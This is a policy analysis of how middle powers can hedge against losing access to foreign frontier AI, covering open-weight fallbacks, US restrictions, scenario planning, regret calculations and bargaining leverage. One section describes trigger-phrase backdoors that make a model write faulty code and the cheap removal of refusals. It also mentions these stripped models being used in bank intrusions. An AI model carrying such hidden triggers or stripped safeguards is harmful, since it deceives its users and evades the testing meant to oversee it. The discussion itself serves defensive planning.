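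The Chinese and American governments both hope that foreign users will come to depend on their models. A 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote in a letter that global customers should build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". A state that replaces a Chinese open-weight model with an American one is still using a model from a country whose government hopes it will become dependent.

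Downloading a model limits foreign control over it, but only for the current version. Leicht asks whether China would keep releasing strong models once other countries relied on them. Developers' heavy losses give them a commercial reason to stop, and Alibaba has already tried reserving its most advanced Qwen model for its own cloud customers. Developers may also have a legal reason, because China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A strong general-purpose model can do both. If officials applied the rules to such models, future releases might be weakest at the security work for which a state most needs a good fallback.

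American policy may slow the releases too. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose that each new model is five months behind the frontier at release. Just before its replacement arrives, a state's copy would be 11 months behind if releases came every six months, and 17 months behind if they came every twelve. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba would fill some of the gaps, unless the same restrictions slowed them too.

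This is a strong objection to relying on open-weight models in contests with an opponent who has the latest model. It matters much less for translation or filing.

### What has the United States done since July?

Kimi K3's launch revived a debate in Washington about limiting the use of Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites an Axios report, officials considered procurement rules, security warnings and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights.

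Two industry letters opposed restrictions. One came from nearly 200 startups in the new Little Tech Association, which asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the startups warned a ban would kill hundreds of companies and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft published the other letter on 24 July, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic. This letter defends open weights in general and never mentions China, so it is weaker evidence that large companies would oppose restrictions on Chinese models.

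The US administration has so far done less than it discussed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had put no developer on the Entity List in response to the copying allegations. In November officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Meanwhile, a US government website had been using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

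A listing might not achieve much anyway. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, and people continue to download its models.

Congress may go further. The recommendations that the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee published on 20 November include tracking where Chinese models are running, building an American alternative and working with allies on lasting rules. ORF Middle East, a think tank, expects states that use Chinese models widely to face the kind of American scrutiny that Huawei's telephone equipment drew.

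None of this can erase a copy on a ministry's own disks, but it could make the copy harder to keep. American officials were already worried that some of Anthropic's foreign partners were too close to China. They might ask a state to give up Kimi K3 as a condition of access to Mythos, which would leave the state without that fallback if its access were later cut off. A government can lower this risk by telling American officials early what the fallback is for, keeping it on a separate network from the American model, and also holding a tested American open-weight model, even if it is weaker.

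### Bias and hidden behaviour

ORF Middle East argues that open weights move the opacity from the supplier to the model, because the buyer still can't see the training data or which behavior the developer rewarded during training. A developer could train a model to write faulty code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and testers who never tried that phrase would miss the problem. The House committees also warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

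Government tests of these models have mostly measured ability. CAISI, the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while AISI's estimate, for cyber tasks alone, was five months. The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills. A ministry can use these results to decide whether a model is capable enough, but they don't rule out hidden behaviour.

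The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that anyone, including government evaluators, can examine and test open weights, and that restrictions would only make the models harder for Americans to inspect. This is a fair point against closed models, which outsiders can inspect even less. But an engineer can't read 2.8 trillion weights line by line as they could program code. More testing makes a hidden fault less likely but can't rule one out.

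The better protection is to limit the damage a bad answer could do. A model on a network with no outgoing connection can't send documents outside it. A second model from another country can review the code it writes, and a person can approve changes to important systems. Engineers should also check the code that comes with the weights. One standard way of loading Kimi K3 runs code from Moonshot's download page, and an attacker could hide something there more easily than in the weights.

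Political bias is easier to find than a hidden trigger. It hardly matters when a model is ranking software patches, but it could matter a great deal in a briefing on Taiwan. Further training can reduce it. The news company Thomson Reuters told its own reporters that it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality, and it runs the retrained model on its own infrastructure.

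### Missing safeguards

Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's refusals. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. They report that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They also report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier.

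The committees conclude that Chinese models can no longer safely be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is within the range of four to seven months that British testers had already measured, so the finding mostly confirms the earlier estimate.

These are serious reasons to worry about releasing such models, but much weaker reasons for a ministry not to use them, because attackers have the same files whatever the ministry decides. A model that rarely refuses can even be an advantage for a security team.

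Before letting citizens use the model in a public service, the state would have to add and test its own filters. Staff also need protection from the model's mistakes. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Woodward and Rogoyski note that any organisation can practise such containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

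### Less copying from American models

The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, and say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs on a large scale. If they are right, open-weight models could fall further behind as American companies block distillation. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The new chip rule arrived at almost the same time, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers under pressure from both the rule and the limits on distillation.

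It is hard to judge from outside how much this will slow them, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of their progress comes from distillation. Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than its predecessor. The company has an interest in saying so, but it would keep improvements of that kind even if distillation ended completely. New models will most likely keep coming but trail further behind the frontier. A state would see the gap widen in its own tests within a release or two, and could then stop relying on open-weight models as the fallback for its most demanding work.

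Relying on Chinese open-weight models also carries a legal risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The signatories of the Microsoft letter want the law to target unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general, which they call a widely used technique. Kimi K3's licence expressly excludes any guarantee that the model doesn't infringe others' rights, so a state facing a claim from an American developer could not recover the cost from Moonshot.

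### Keeping the fallback ready

An open-weight model works as a fallback if the state has the weights, chips and engineers before it loses access to its main model, and if its most important offices have already used the fallback for their real work. Preparing the offices is harder than buying the equipment, because an office that has spent two years adapting its instructions, forms and software to an American model may find that half of them fail on a Chinese one.

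Each office can start by listing the tasks that must continue during a cut-off and collecting perhaps 200 past examples, with the answers it would accept. Engineers run these examples on the fallback after every software update. They should also run them on each promising new open-weight model and switch only if it does better. Keeping two copies of the weights in different places, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody has altered them, costs almost nothing by comparison.

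A drill finds problems that such tests miss. Four times a year, without warning, the government could disconnect the main model for a day and measure how long each office takes to switch to the fallback, how many tasks it completes to the usual standard and how long people wait for answers. One drill a year should last longer, because staff can postpone almost any task for a day and the June shutdown lasted eighteen days.

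Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's answers may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model began. Staff therefore have to save their work and restart the task instead of switching halfway through. A drill would quickly expose this problem, but officials who first discovered it during a real cut-off might well conclude that the fallback was broken.

The installation should also do regular work in normal times, such as translating confidential documents, so that engineers notice a failed chip within a week and some staff already know how the model behaves. When the main supply stops, this routine work has to give way to the tasks on the list. If a drill shows that the installation can't handle all of those tasks, the government can buy more chips or shorten the list while its main supplier is still working.

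## How should uncertainty about AI progress change the choice?

Chips, engineers and drills are insurance against losing access to a foreign model. This insurance is worth more the closer the fallback model comes to the one it replaces. Nobody knows how far behind the fallback will be when a data centre ordered today opens. A government therefore has to choose before it knows the size of the gap, and some choices will do much less harm than others if it guesses wrong.

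### Four possible worlds

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sorted possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. This gives four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

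In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group makes systems that nobody else can easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States holds its lead in chips. The American government then has a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect allied governments and companies to lobby for tiers of access, while the public gets little or none. Countries that have nothing the United States needs lose out. The paper suggests that some middle powers find a place in the AI supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. Henry Farrell, who helped develop the theory of weaponised interdependence, warns in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries this.

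The other three names fit the remaining combinations of the two variables, and each combination shows roughly what a small state would face. Under Tiered Access, the best models are still far better than the rest, but they change slowly. A state on a low tier loses a great deal, but it has years to bargain for a higher one, and any agreement it wins stays useful for longer. Leicht writes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that if the great powers treated AI as a military asset, a middle power bargaining for access would have to make itself indispensable to one of them and prove that it could guard model weights and stop leaks.

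In Transform or Die, almost everybody, including foreign competitors and attackers, can get AI that is nearly as good as the best. Being cut off from a foreign model does little damage because a close substitute is available. The losers are states that change too slowly, such as one whose health service takes three years to approve software that improves every few months.

Adopt for Advantage is the mildest of the four scenarios. The frontier moves slowly, cheap models keep up with it, and the gains go to whoever uses the models best. Leicht and Ball want middle powers to compete on that use. A state still needs money to buy chips and services. Leicht compares AI in such a market to oil, which a country can import indefinitely as long as it sells something else.

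### Why the two variables move together

Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are not fully independent, because training that depends on huge amounts of compute can both speed up progress and favour the leading country.

Faster progress also widens the capability gap that any fixed lag creates. If the doubling time of AI's time horizon fell from seven months to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, open-weight developers who trailed by six months would have to cut their lag to about three months to stop the premium from growing. This makes Transform or Die a demanding scenario, because the followers have to speed up along with the leaders.

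RAND, an American research organisation, models a stronger link. It compares blocs of countries by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. Rivals converge in some runs of the model, but in others followers reach a point where they can no longer catch up through better policy or competition. This happens when the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or when the leader reinvests its gains from wide use.

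Policy can widen the gap too. Leicht points out that if harmful misuse became serious enough, even China might have to release fewer open models. Distillation narrows the gap, because developers who manage to copy from a stronger model can learn more from it. On balance, fast progress makes a large premium more likely, so a government that expects it should worry more about Chokepoint World than a simple four-way split would suggest.

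Other scenario exercises divide the future differently. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and splits them into five scenarios by factors such as adoption, jobs and cooperation between countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has five scenarios, which differ in whether automated research drives rapid growth in AI's abilities and in how concentrated AI development becomes.

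Leicht's July 2025 essay considers how useful AI is to armies compared with businesses, which matters a great deal to small states. A producer state can keep AI to itself and still benefit if the technology is mainly a military asset, but if its value is mainly economic, the state benefits only by spreading it through the economy, and probably to allies as well. A large premium on models for designing drugs might therefore lead to high prices without any cut-off, while the same premium on models for breaking into networks might lead to another order like the one in June.

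### How much do forecasters disagree?

The strongest recent evidence for fast progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI's abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

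That range is wide enough to change a state's plans. A six-month lag is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the old pace if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and eighteen months if it is three times as fast. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

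Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself, less than a year away. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more careful. It predicts that AI will automate AI research much sooner than Davidson previously expected, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but researchers could still run short of chips for their experiments a little later. That would slow progress but give the companies with the most chips a larger advantage, which would move the world towards Tiered Access.

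Forecasts from mid-2026 look slow by comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

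The same groups expected this 80 percent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when they were surveyed in April and May to between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The superforecasters' figure implies a doubling time of about six and a half months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7 hours by the end of December and 8 hours early in 2027. The comparison is rough because METR's figure is for tasks that models complete half the time, but even the highest of the three groups' forecasts was probably too low for this kind of work.

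The superforecasters were far more cautious about a broader milestone, AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Their median year was 2047, assuming it happens this century. These answers are consistent if progress on work that a computer can check doesn't carry over easily to other work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, calls whether it carries over the central question about METR's results. One government can therefore face fast progress in its cyber-defence team and slow progress in its foreign ministry, and it would be a mistake to put both in the same box of the matrix.

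Forecasts also move in both directions. According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them only slightly earlier. A ministry that rewrote its strategy after every revision would have reversed itself within about a year, before it could finish building anything. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders at frontier companies think AI could surpass people in every field within three to five years if larger models keep improving predictably, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

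There is less evidence about whether the premium will grow or shrink. In July 2025 Leicht estimated that open-weight models were about six months behind the frontier, and saw some trends that could widen the lag and others that could narrow it. British testers' latest estimate for cyber skills is similar, at four to seven months. The lag looks stable, but the limits on distillation and the American chip rule are too recent to have affected it much.

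### What a government could watch

A government can't settle these disagreements, but it can notice early which way AI progress is heading. The thresholds below are suggestions that each state would have to adjust to its own needs.

| What to watch | Sign of faster progress or a larger premium | Sign of slower progress or a smaller premium |
|---|---|---|
| METR's doubling time, now about 3.6 months | Falls below three months | Rises towards seven months |
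| Tasks that need judgement | Models begin to match people | Gains stay limited to work that a computer can check |
| The fallback's results on the ministry's own tasks | The gap to the main model grows for two releases in a row | The gap shrinks |
| Time before an open-weight model matches a new closed one | More than nine months | Less than four months |
| How developers release their best models | To a short list of partners first | To everybody on the same day |
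| New Chinese open-weight models | Regulators or chip shortages delay them | Major releases continue every six months |

The third row is the most useful because it measures the premium on the state's own work rather than on an outside benchmark. The ministry can get this measurement almost free from the tests that keep its fallback ready. It could also agree in advance how to respond to each result. For example, if the fallback fell behind for two releases, the government might stop buying chips for it and give the money to the diplomats who negotiate access.

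None of these signs would have warned anyone of the June order. A state can use them to adjust its protection over several years, but it needs some protection in place before they change.

### A worked example

Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year to a government, and an open-weight model is worth 100 − g, where g is the frontier premium. Cut-offs block frontier access for a tenth of the time on average, which could mean 36 days every year or one whole year in ten. Keeping a fallback ready costs 4 a year. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a frontier subscription costs the same as running open weights as the main system.

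A government that relies only on frontier models gets 90 whatever the premium g is, because it has nothing during the tenth of the year when it is cut off. A government that uses only open weights gets 100 − g. A government that uses both gets 100 for nine-tenths of the year and 100 − g for the other tenth. Subtracting 4 for the fallback leaves 96 − 0.1g for the year.

| Strategy | g = 3 | g = 20 | g = 80 | Largest regret |
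|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 7 |
| Open weights only | 97 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Both | 95.7 | 94 | 88 | 2 |

A strategy's regret is how much less it yields than the best strategy would have in the same circumstances. If g is 3, a government that relied only on frontier models gets 90 instead of 97, a regret of 7. If g is 80, a government that relied only on open-weight models gets 20 instead of 90, a regret of 70. Having both is the best choice only when g is 20, but its regret is never more than 2.

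This result does not depend on the three values chosen. Leaving aside the price of the fallback, a government with both does at least as well as it would with either one alone. Its regret therefore cannot exceed that price, which here is 4. A minister can present that figure to the finance ministry without defending a forecast of AI progress.

Adding probabilities hardly changes the result, even though the usual objection to minimising regret is that it gives unlikely worlds as much weight as likely ones. If g can be only 3 or 20, a government does better to drop frontier access only if it is more than about 92 percent sure that g is 3. If g can be only 20 or 80, it does better to drop the fallback only if it is more than two-thirds sure that g is 80. Leicht argues similarly, without numbers, that although the future may not require the very best AI, the odds that it will are good enough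 that a responsible middle power should not give up access.

The three columns can also describe three offices in the same year. A translation office might have a premium of 3, in which case it could use open weights alone. A cyber-defence team might have a premium of 80, in which case it might do better to spend its money on something other than a fallback.

### Where the answer flips

A fallback isn't worth paying for when the premium is very large, because it can do so little of the work. If g is 80, a full year's use of the fallback is worth only 20. The government needs it for a tenth of the year, so it pays 4 for something worth 2.

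The cyber-defence team could instead spend the 4 on making a cut-off less likely, for instance by giving the supplier's government a reason to keep it connected. If this halved the time lost, the team would get 100 − 5 − 4 = 91, compared with 88 from a fallback and 90 from doing nothing. With g at 20, prevention would also yield 91, but a fallback would yield 94. The first office should therefore spend the money on prevention, while the second would do better with a fallback.

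The fallback's price and the expected length of cut-offs matter just as much as the premium.

| Share of the year lost | Fallback's yearly cost | Open weights only is best | Both is best | Frontier only is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | g below 4.4 | g from 4.4 to 60 | g above 60 |
| 5% | 4 | g below 4.2 | g from 4.2 to 20 | g above 20 |
| 20% | 4 | g below 5 | g from 5 to 80 | g above 80 |
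| 10% | 1 | g below 1.1 | g from 1.1 to 90 | g above 90 |
| 10% | 8 | g below 8.9 | g from 8.9 to 20 | g above 20 |
| 1% | 4 | g below 1 | Never | g above 1 |

The June shutdown took up about 5 percent of a year. If a similar shutdown happened every year, a fallback that cost 4 would be worthwhile only for premiums up to 20. If it happened once in five years, the state would lose access for an average of 1 percent of the time, and the same fallback would not be worthwhile at any premium. This is a real argument against expensive sovereign systems, at least for work that can stop for a few weeks. It is much weaker against a small installation that serves only essential offices, because a fallback that costs 1 instead of 4 is worthwhile at almost any premium when cut-offs take up a tenth of the year.

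The example also assumes that an office without a model loses only the benefit of AI. But a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model could be worse off without it than if it had never used one, because staff may have forgotten the old procedure. If such an office did harm at a yearly rate of more than 20 while it had no model, even a fallback with a premium of 80 would be worth buying. Keeping some staff trained to work without AI could provide part of the same protection for less.

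Cut-offs are also more likely when the premium is large. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect restrictions to become more aggressive if progress accelerates. Suppose the state loses access for 2 percent of the year when g is 3, 10 percent when it is 20, and 30 percent when it is 80. Frontier access alone then yields 98, 90 and 70, while access plus a fallback yields about 96, 94 and 72. At the largest premium, having the fallback is again slightly better than not having it, but the state still loses 28 of its 100. Halving the time without access would recover 12 of those 28, far more than the state would be likely to gain by running its fallback better.

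Leicht distinguishes two risks less severe than a full cut-off. The milder is that a supplier raises prices or offers a weaker version, which a state can limit by keeping rival suppliers available. The other is that a supplier short of chips throttles its foreign customers to keep computing power for its own training runs or domestic users. A fallback is particularly useful then, because the state can move its easiest work, where the premium is small, to the fallback and save its remaining frontier capacity for the hardest.

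### When does waiting pay?

If the right choice depends on facts that will become clearer, a government may gain by waiting to decide. Economists call this gain option value. It is largest when the decision is hard to reverse, useful information will arrive soon, and waiting does little harm.

Suppose a national computing centre costs 30. It is worth 60 if open-weight models stay close to the frontier, because the state can run them there, and only 10 if they fall far behind. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the centre's expected worth is 35 and building now has an expected gain of 5. If the government waits a year and learns which outcome it faces, it builds only if the models have stayed close. Even if the late start reduces the centre's worth from 60 to 50, waiting has a half chance of gaining 20, for an expected gain of 10, twice that of building now.

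The result changes if delay reduces the centre's value by more. If the state loses its place in the queue for a grid connection and the centre is then worth only 35, waiting yields 2.5, less than the 5 expected from building at once. Waiting is also a mistake if the government learns nothing during the year, because it then faces the same uncertainty with a smaller possible payoff, and its expected gain falls from 5 to 0. Forecasters have often changed their minds, so ministers should be suspicious of any plan that relies on the uncertainty being resolved by next year.

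Often the best course is to pay a little to keep the choice open. If the government spent 2 on a site and a grid connection and postponed buying the chips, the centre would still be worth 50 in the good case, and the expected gain would be 8. The government could also train a few engineers on a small installation before deciding on a large one. Winter-Levy and colleagues also recommend preserving options and gathering information where the right choice isn't clear.

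They also warn that countries that wait for complete clarity may be too late. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s as big bets that succeeded. A fair test would also count the countries whose big industrial bets failed, but the examples do show why countries have to develop skills, power and factories before they can be certain of the demand for them.

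Rapid AI progress makes the choice harder because a large data centre takes about two years to build. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. With a doubling time of seven months, it would grow about elevenfold. No government can specify today exactly what such a centre should run, so it makes sense to buy the land and power first and choose the chips as late as possible. States that need American licences have less freedom to wait, because a licence they could get this year may be unavailable later.

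Bargaining is the hardest step to postpone. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises states to negotiate as early as they can, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Leicht would buy only enough computing power for crucial work at home and otherwise strengthen industries that AI makes more valuable, such as robotics or advanced manufacturing. If AI disappointed, the state would still have better factories, but a national frontier model would lose much of its value. It is useful to check any large investment made under uncertainty for this risk.

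Leicht also observes, in *Import Imperatives*, that a country can't stockpile AI capability as it can stockpile oil. But some work done with AI, such as rewritten government software and fixes for security flaws, remains useful after access is cut off. A state that is unsure how long its access will last can do this work first and put off everyday uses, which stop when access does.

### A formula for managed interdependence

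The worked example covers one office and one supplier. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) considers a planner who divides a whole national budget. Singh and Sengupta both work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four pillars: data, compute, control over models, and norms (how well AI fits local languages and values).

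Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1 that rises with spending, but ever more slowly:

score = 1 − e^(−a × spending)

Here a measures how well the country turns money into capability. If a is 0.1, the first 10 units of spending raise the score from 0 to 0.63, and the next 10 raise it only to 0.86. Control over models also gets a bonus equal to θ × data score × compute score, where θ measures how much data and computing power help each other. If θ is 0.4, a country that scores 0.5 on both gets a bonus of 0.1. A country that scores 0.9 on compute and 0.1 on data gets only 0.036, although its two scores add up to the same total. The second country illustrates a common mistake, in which a government buys thousands of chips but has little to run on them.

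The planner also chooses openness, O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign clouds, models and research. Openness brings benefits that level off, b × ln(1 + kO), and a risk from dependence that rises in a straight line, eO. Total welfare is

α × sovereignty + (1 − α) × benefits of openness − λ × risk,

where sovereignty is a weighted average of the four scores, α is the weight the government gives it, and λ is how much the government minds risk. The planner increases openness until the next small step adds as much risk as benefit. The best level is

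O* = (1 − α)b ÷ (λe) − 1/k,

or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside 0 to 1. The matching rule for the budget is to fund each pillar until the last unit of money buys the same gain in sovereignty everywhere.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and full openness are rarely best, but their formula alone doesn't establish this. With α = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, the best openness is 0.375 if λe is 0.8. Full openness is best if λe is below 0.4, and isolation is best if it is above 2. If a government's fear of dependence doubled after June, raising λe from 0.8 to 1.6, it would cut its openness to 0.06. The case for partial openness therefore depends on evidence about the size of the risk, which the model takes as given.

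They advise India's government to match spending on language data with booked hours on national chips, and to aim to keep those chips busy more than 75 percent of the time. India would still import tools and take part in foreign research, but it would run AI for sensitive public services inside the country and keep domestic fallbacks for critical work. They think Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have more money and put more weight on sovereignty, should also choose a middle level of openness with strong safeguards.

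They also calculate a minimum return that Indian projects should meet. They take an older estimate that each rupee of public money costs the economy 1.54 to 2.17 rupees and divide it by an α of 0.7, which gives a minimum of 2.2 to 3.1. But the model measures sovereignty on an index from 0 to 1, while the estimate is in rupees. The minimum means little until somebody makes the difficult political decision of how many rupees a point of sovereignty is worth.

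The model omits several things that matter to a state that depends on frontier AI. Sovereignty depends only on spending, so a country could cut itself off entirely and still buy all the chips it wanted. In reality, almost every state has to import them. A pillar's score also never falls once the state has paid for it, whereas a national AI model loses value each time the frontier advances. Finally, everything happens in a single period, so waiting has no value, options never expire, and the feedback loops that RAND examines, which can make a lag permanent, cannot occur.

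The formula can also give the same best level of openness, O*, for a calm world and a dangerous one. O* depends on the ratio of benefits to risk, so it doesn't change if both double, as they might on the way to Chokepoint World. The state would use as much foreign AI as before but have twice as much to lose. It would have far more reason to reduce the risk per unit of openness, but the planner can't, because the model treats that risk as fixed and the supplier never responds to the state's actions. Real suppliers do respond, and a state that controls something they need can make them less willing to cut off its access.

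## What can a small state offer in exchange for access?

A supplier may promise access in good faith and still break the promise after an election, a security scare or a shortage of chips. The promise is more credible if the supplier or its government would lose something by breaking it. A state's leverage is whatever it controls that would cause this loss.

Suppose the US government values the security gained by cutting off a model's foreign users at 10, and the harm from complaints and lost sales at 2. It will probably cut them off, whatever agreements it has signed. If one of the affected states would respond by withholding a component worth 15 to the US, the government does better to keep that state connected. But US officials also have to believe the threat. If the state would lose 30 in exports by withholding the component, and access is worth only 20 to it, they have good reason to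 doubt that it would follow through.

The losses from a cut-off also have to matter to whoever orders it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the cut-off, apparently with little thought for allies, but Anthropic lost the sales. A small state's leverage can prevent a cut-off only if officials know about it before they act.

### What states have to offer

Control over parts of the chip supply chain gives a state the most leverage because those parts take the longest to replace. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, and Taiwan has TSMC's factories. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a projection that South Korea would make more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025. Brookings also lists optics, wafers, materials and measuring equipment from Japan and Europe. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable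 in those where AI weakens middle powers most.

Very few states have a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, and those few share control of it with other states. American export rules reach some equipment made abroad with American technology, which is one reason ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has given the Netherlands so little influence over those rules. A state can also lose a chokepoint by letting a foreign buyer take over the company that holds it. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain and advises governments to give themselves the power to block similar sales.

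More states, including the Gulf monarchies, Norway and Brazil, can offer electricity and land for data centres. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as all of Estonia uses in a year. A developer can easily choose another country before construction, but replacing a running site could take about two years, so the host has more leverage once the site is running than it had when it signed.

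Minerals give a state slower leverage. Chile and Argentina have lithium, and Kazakhstan has a wide range of metals, but factories hold stocks and can look for other mines. A mineral embargo might take months to hurt anyone, while a developer can switch off a model within hours. Panama can offer its position on a shipping route. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US State Department plans to use Panama's ports to test a system for speeding up shipments of chips and minerals.

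A small state can offer capital, which frontier developers need in large amounts. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion when OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggests that middle powers buy stakes in the leading companies in return for guarantees of access. An investor has the most influence before it pays. Afterwards it holds a minority stake in a company that must still obey American export orders, so a fund keeps more leverage if it pays in instalments.

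A large market also gives a state some influence, but few small states have one. A government that bought 100,000 subscriptions at $30 a month would pay $36 million a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent in 2025. Forethought argues that the more widely a country uses frontier AI, the more the developer loses by cutting it off. The country also loses more, and if it is small, this second effect is almost certainly larger. A ministry that puts AI into every office therefore benefits from it but becomes more vulnerable to a cut-off, and gains very little leverage.

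Data that nobody else has, such as Japan's factory-floor records or a complete national health register, can be valuable. But a developer that has copied the data no longer needs the state. The state keeps more control if developers have to train on the state's machines and return for each new version.

Expertise in testing models gives a government something to offer developers. But AISI's work on Fable's safeguards did not get Britain an exemption in June or, reportedly, early access to Mythos 5.1. A government that tests models gets early access while the developer finds the tests useful, but the developer can do without them.

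### Why a threat may work only once

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes leverage as a possible "depreciating asset", because a state may be able to use it, or even threaten to, only once before its customers look elsewhere. The memo came out of a workshop that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held with the Carnegie Endowment during the June shutdown.

Suppose one country makes a part that every AI chip needs, and a rival factory would cost $5 billion and take three years to build. Nobody builds it while the supply is reliable. Once the country threatens to withhold the part, $5 billion seems a small price for a second supplier. Three years later, the country has lost its leverage and many of its sales, so the threat was worthwhile only if it won something that lasts longer than three years.

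Brookings therefore warns middle powers against using their place in the supply chain to apply pressure. It would prefer that they make the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. Forethought goes much further, proposing that if the United States refused access, allies should turn to China and sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to America. It suggests that allies could later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise.

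Forethought concedes that selling to China is well outside what governments would now consider. The threat is also not credible, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American military protection and could lose far more by changing sides than by losing access to a model. China is drafting export controls of its own. The United States would let foreigners install a means of destroying its infrastructure only if it were desperate for chips.

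Forethought is more persuasive about timing. It gives small states another reason to bargain early, which is that each ally's contribution will matter less if AI makes the United States much richer and stronger.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Forethought and Leicht both propose that middle powers host data centres for American developers. In Leicht's version, the host builds quickly and offers the capacity for inference in exchange for commercial parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the host country. Forethought also wants comparable access for the host's armed forces.

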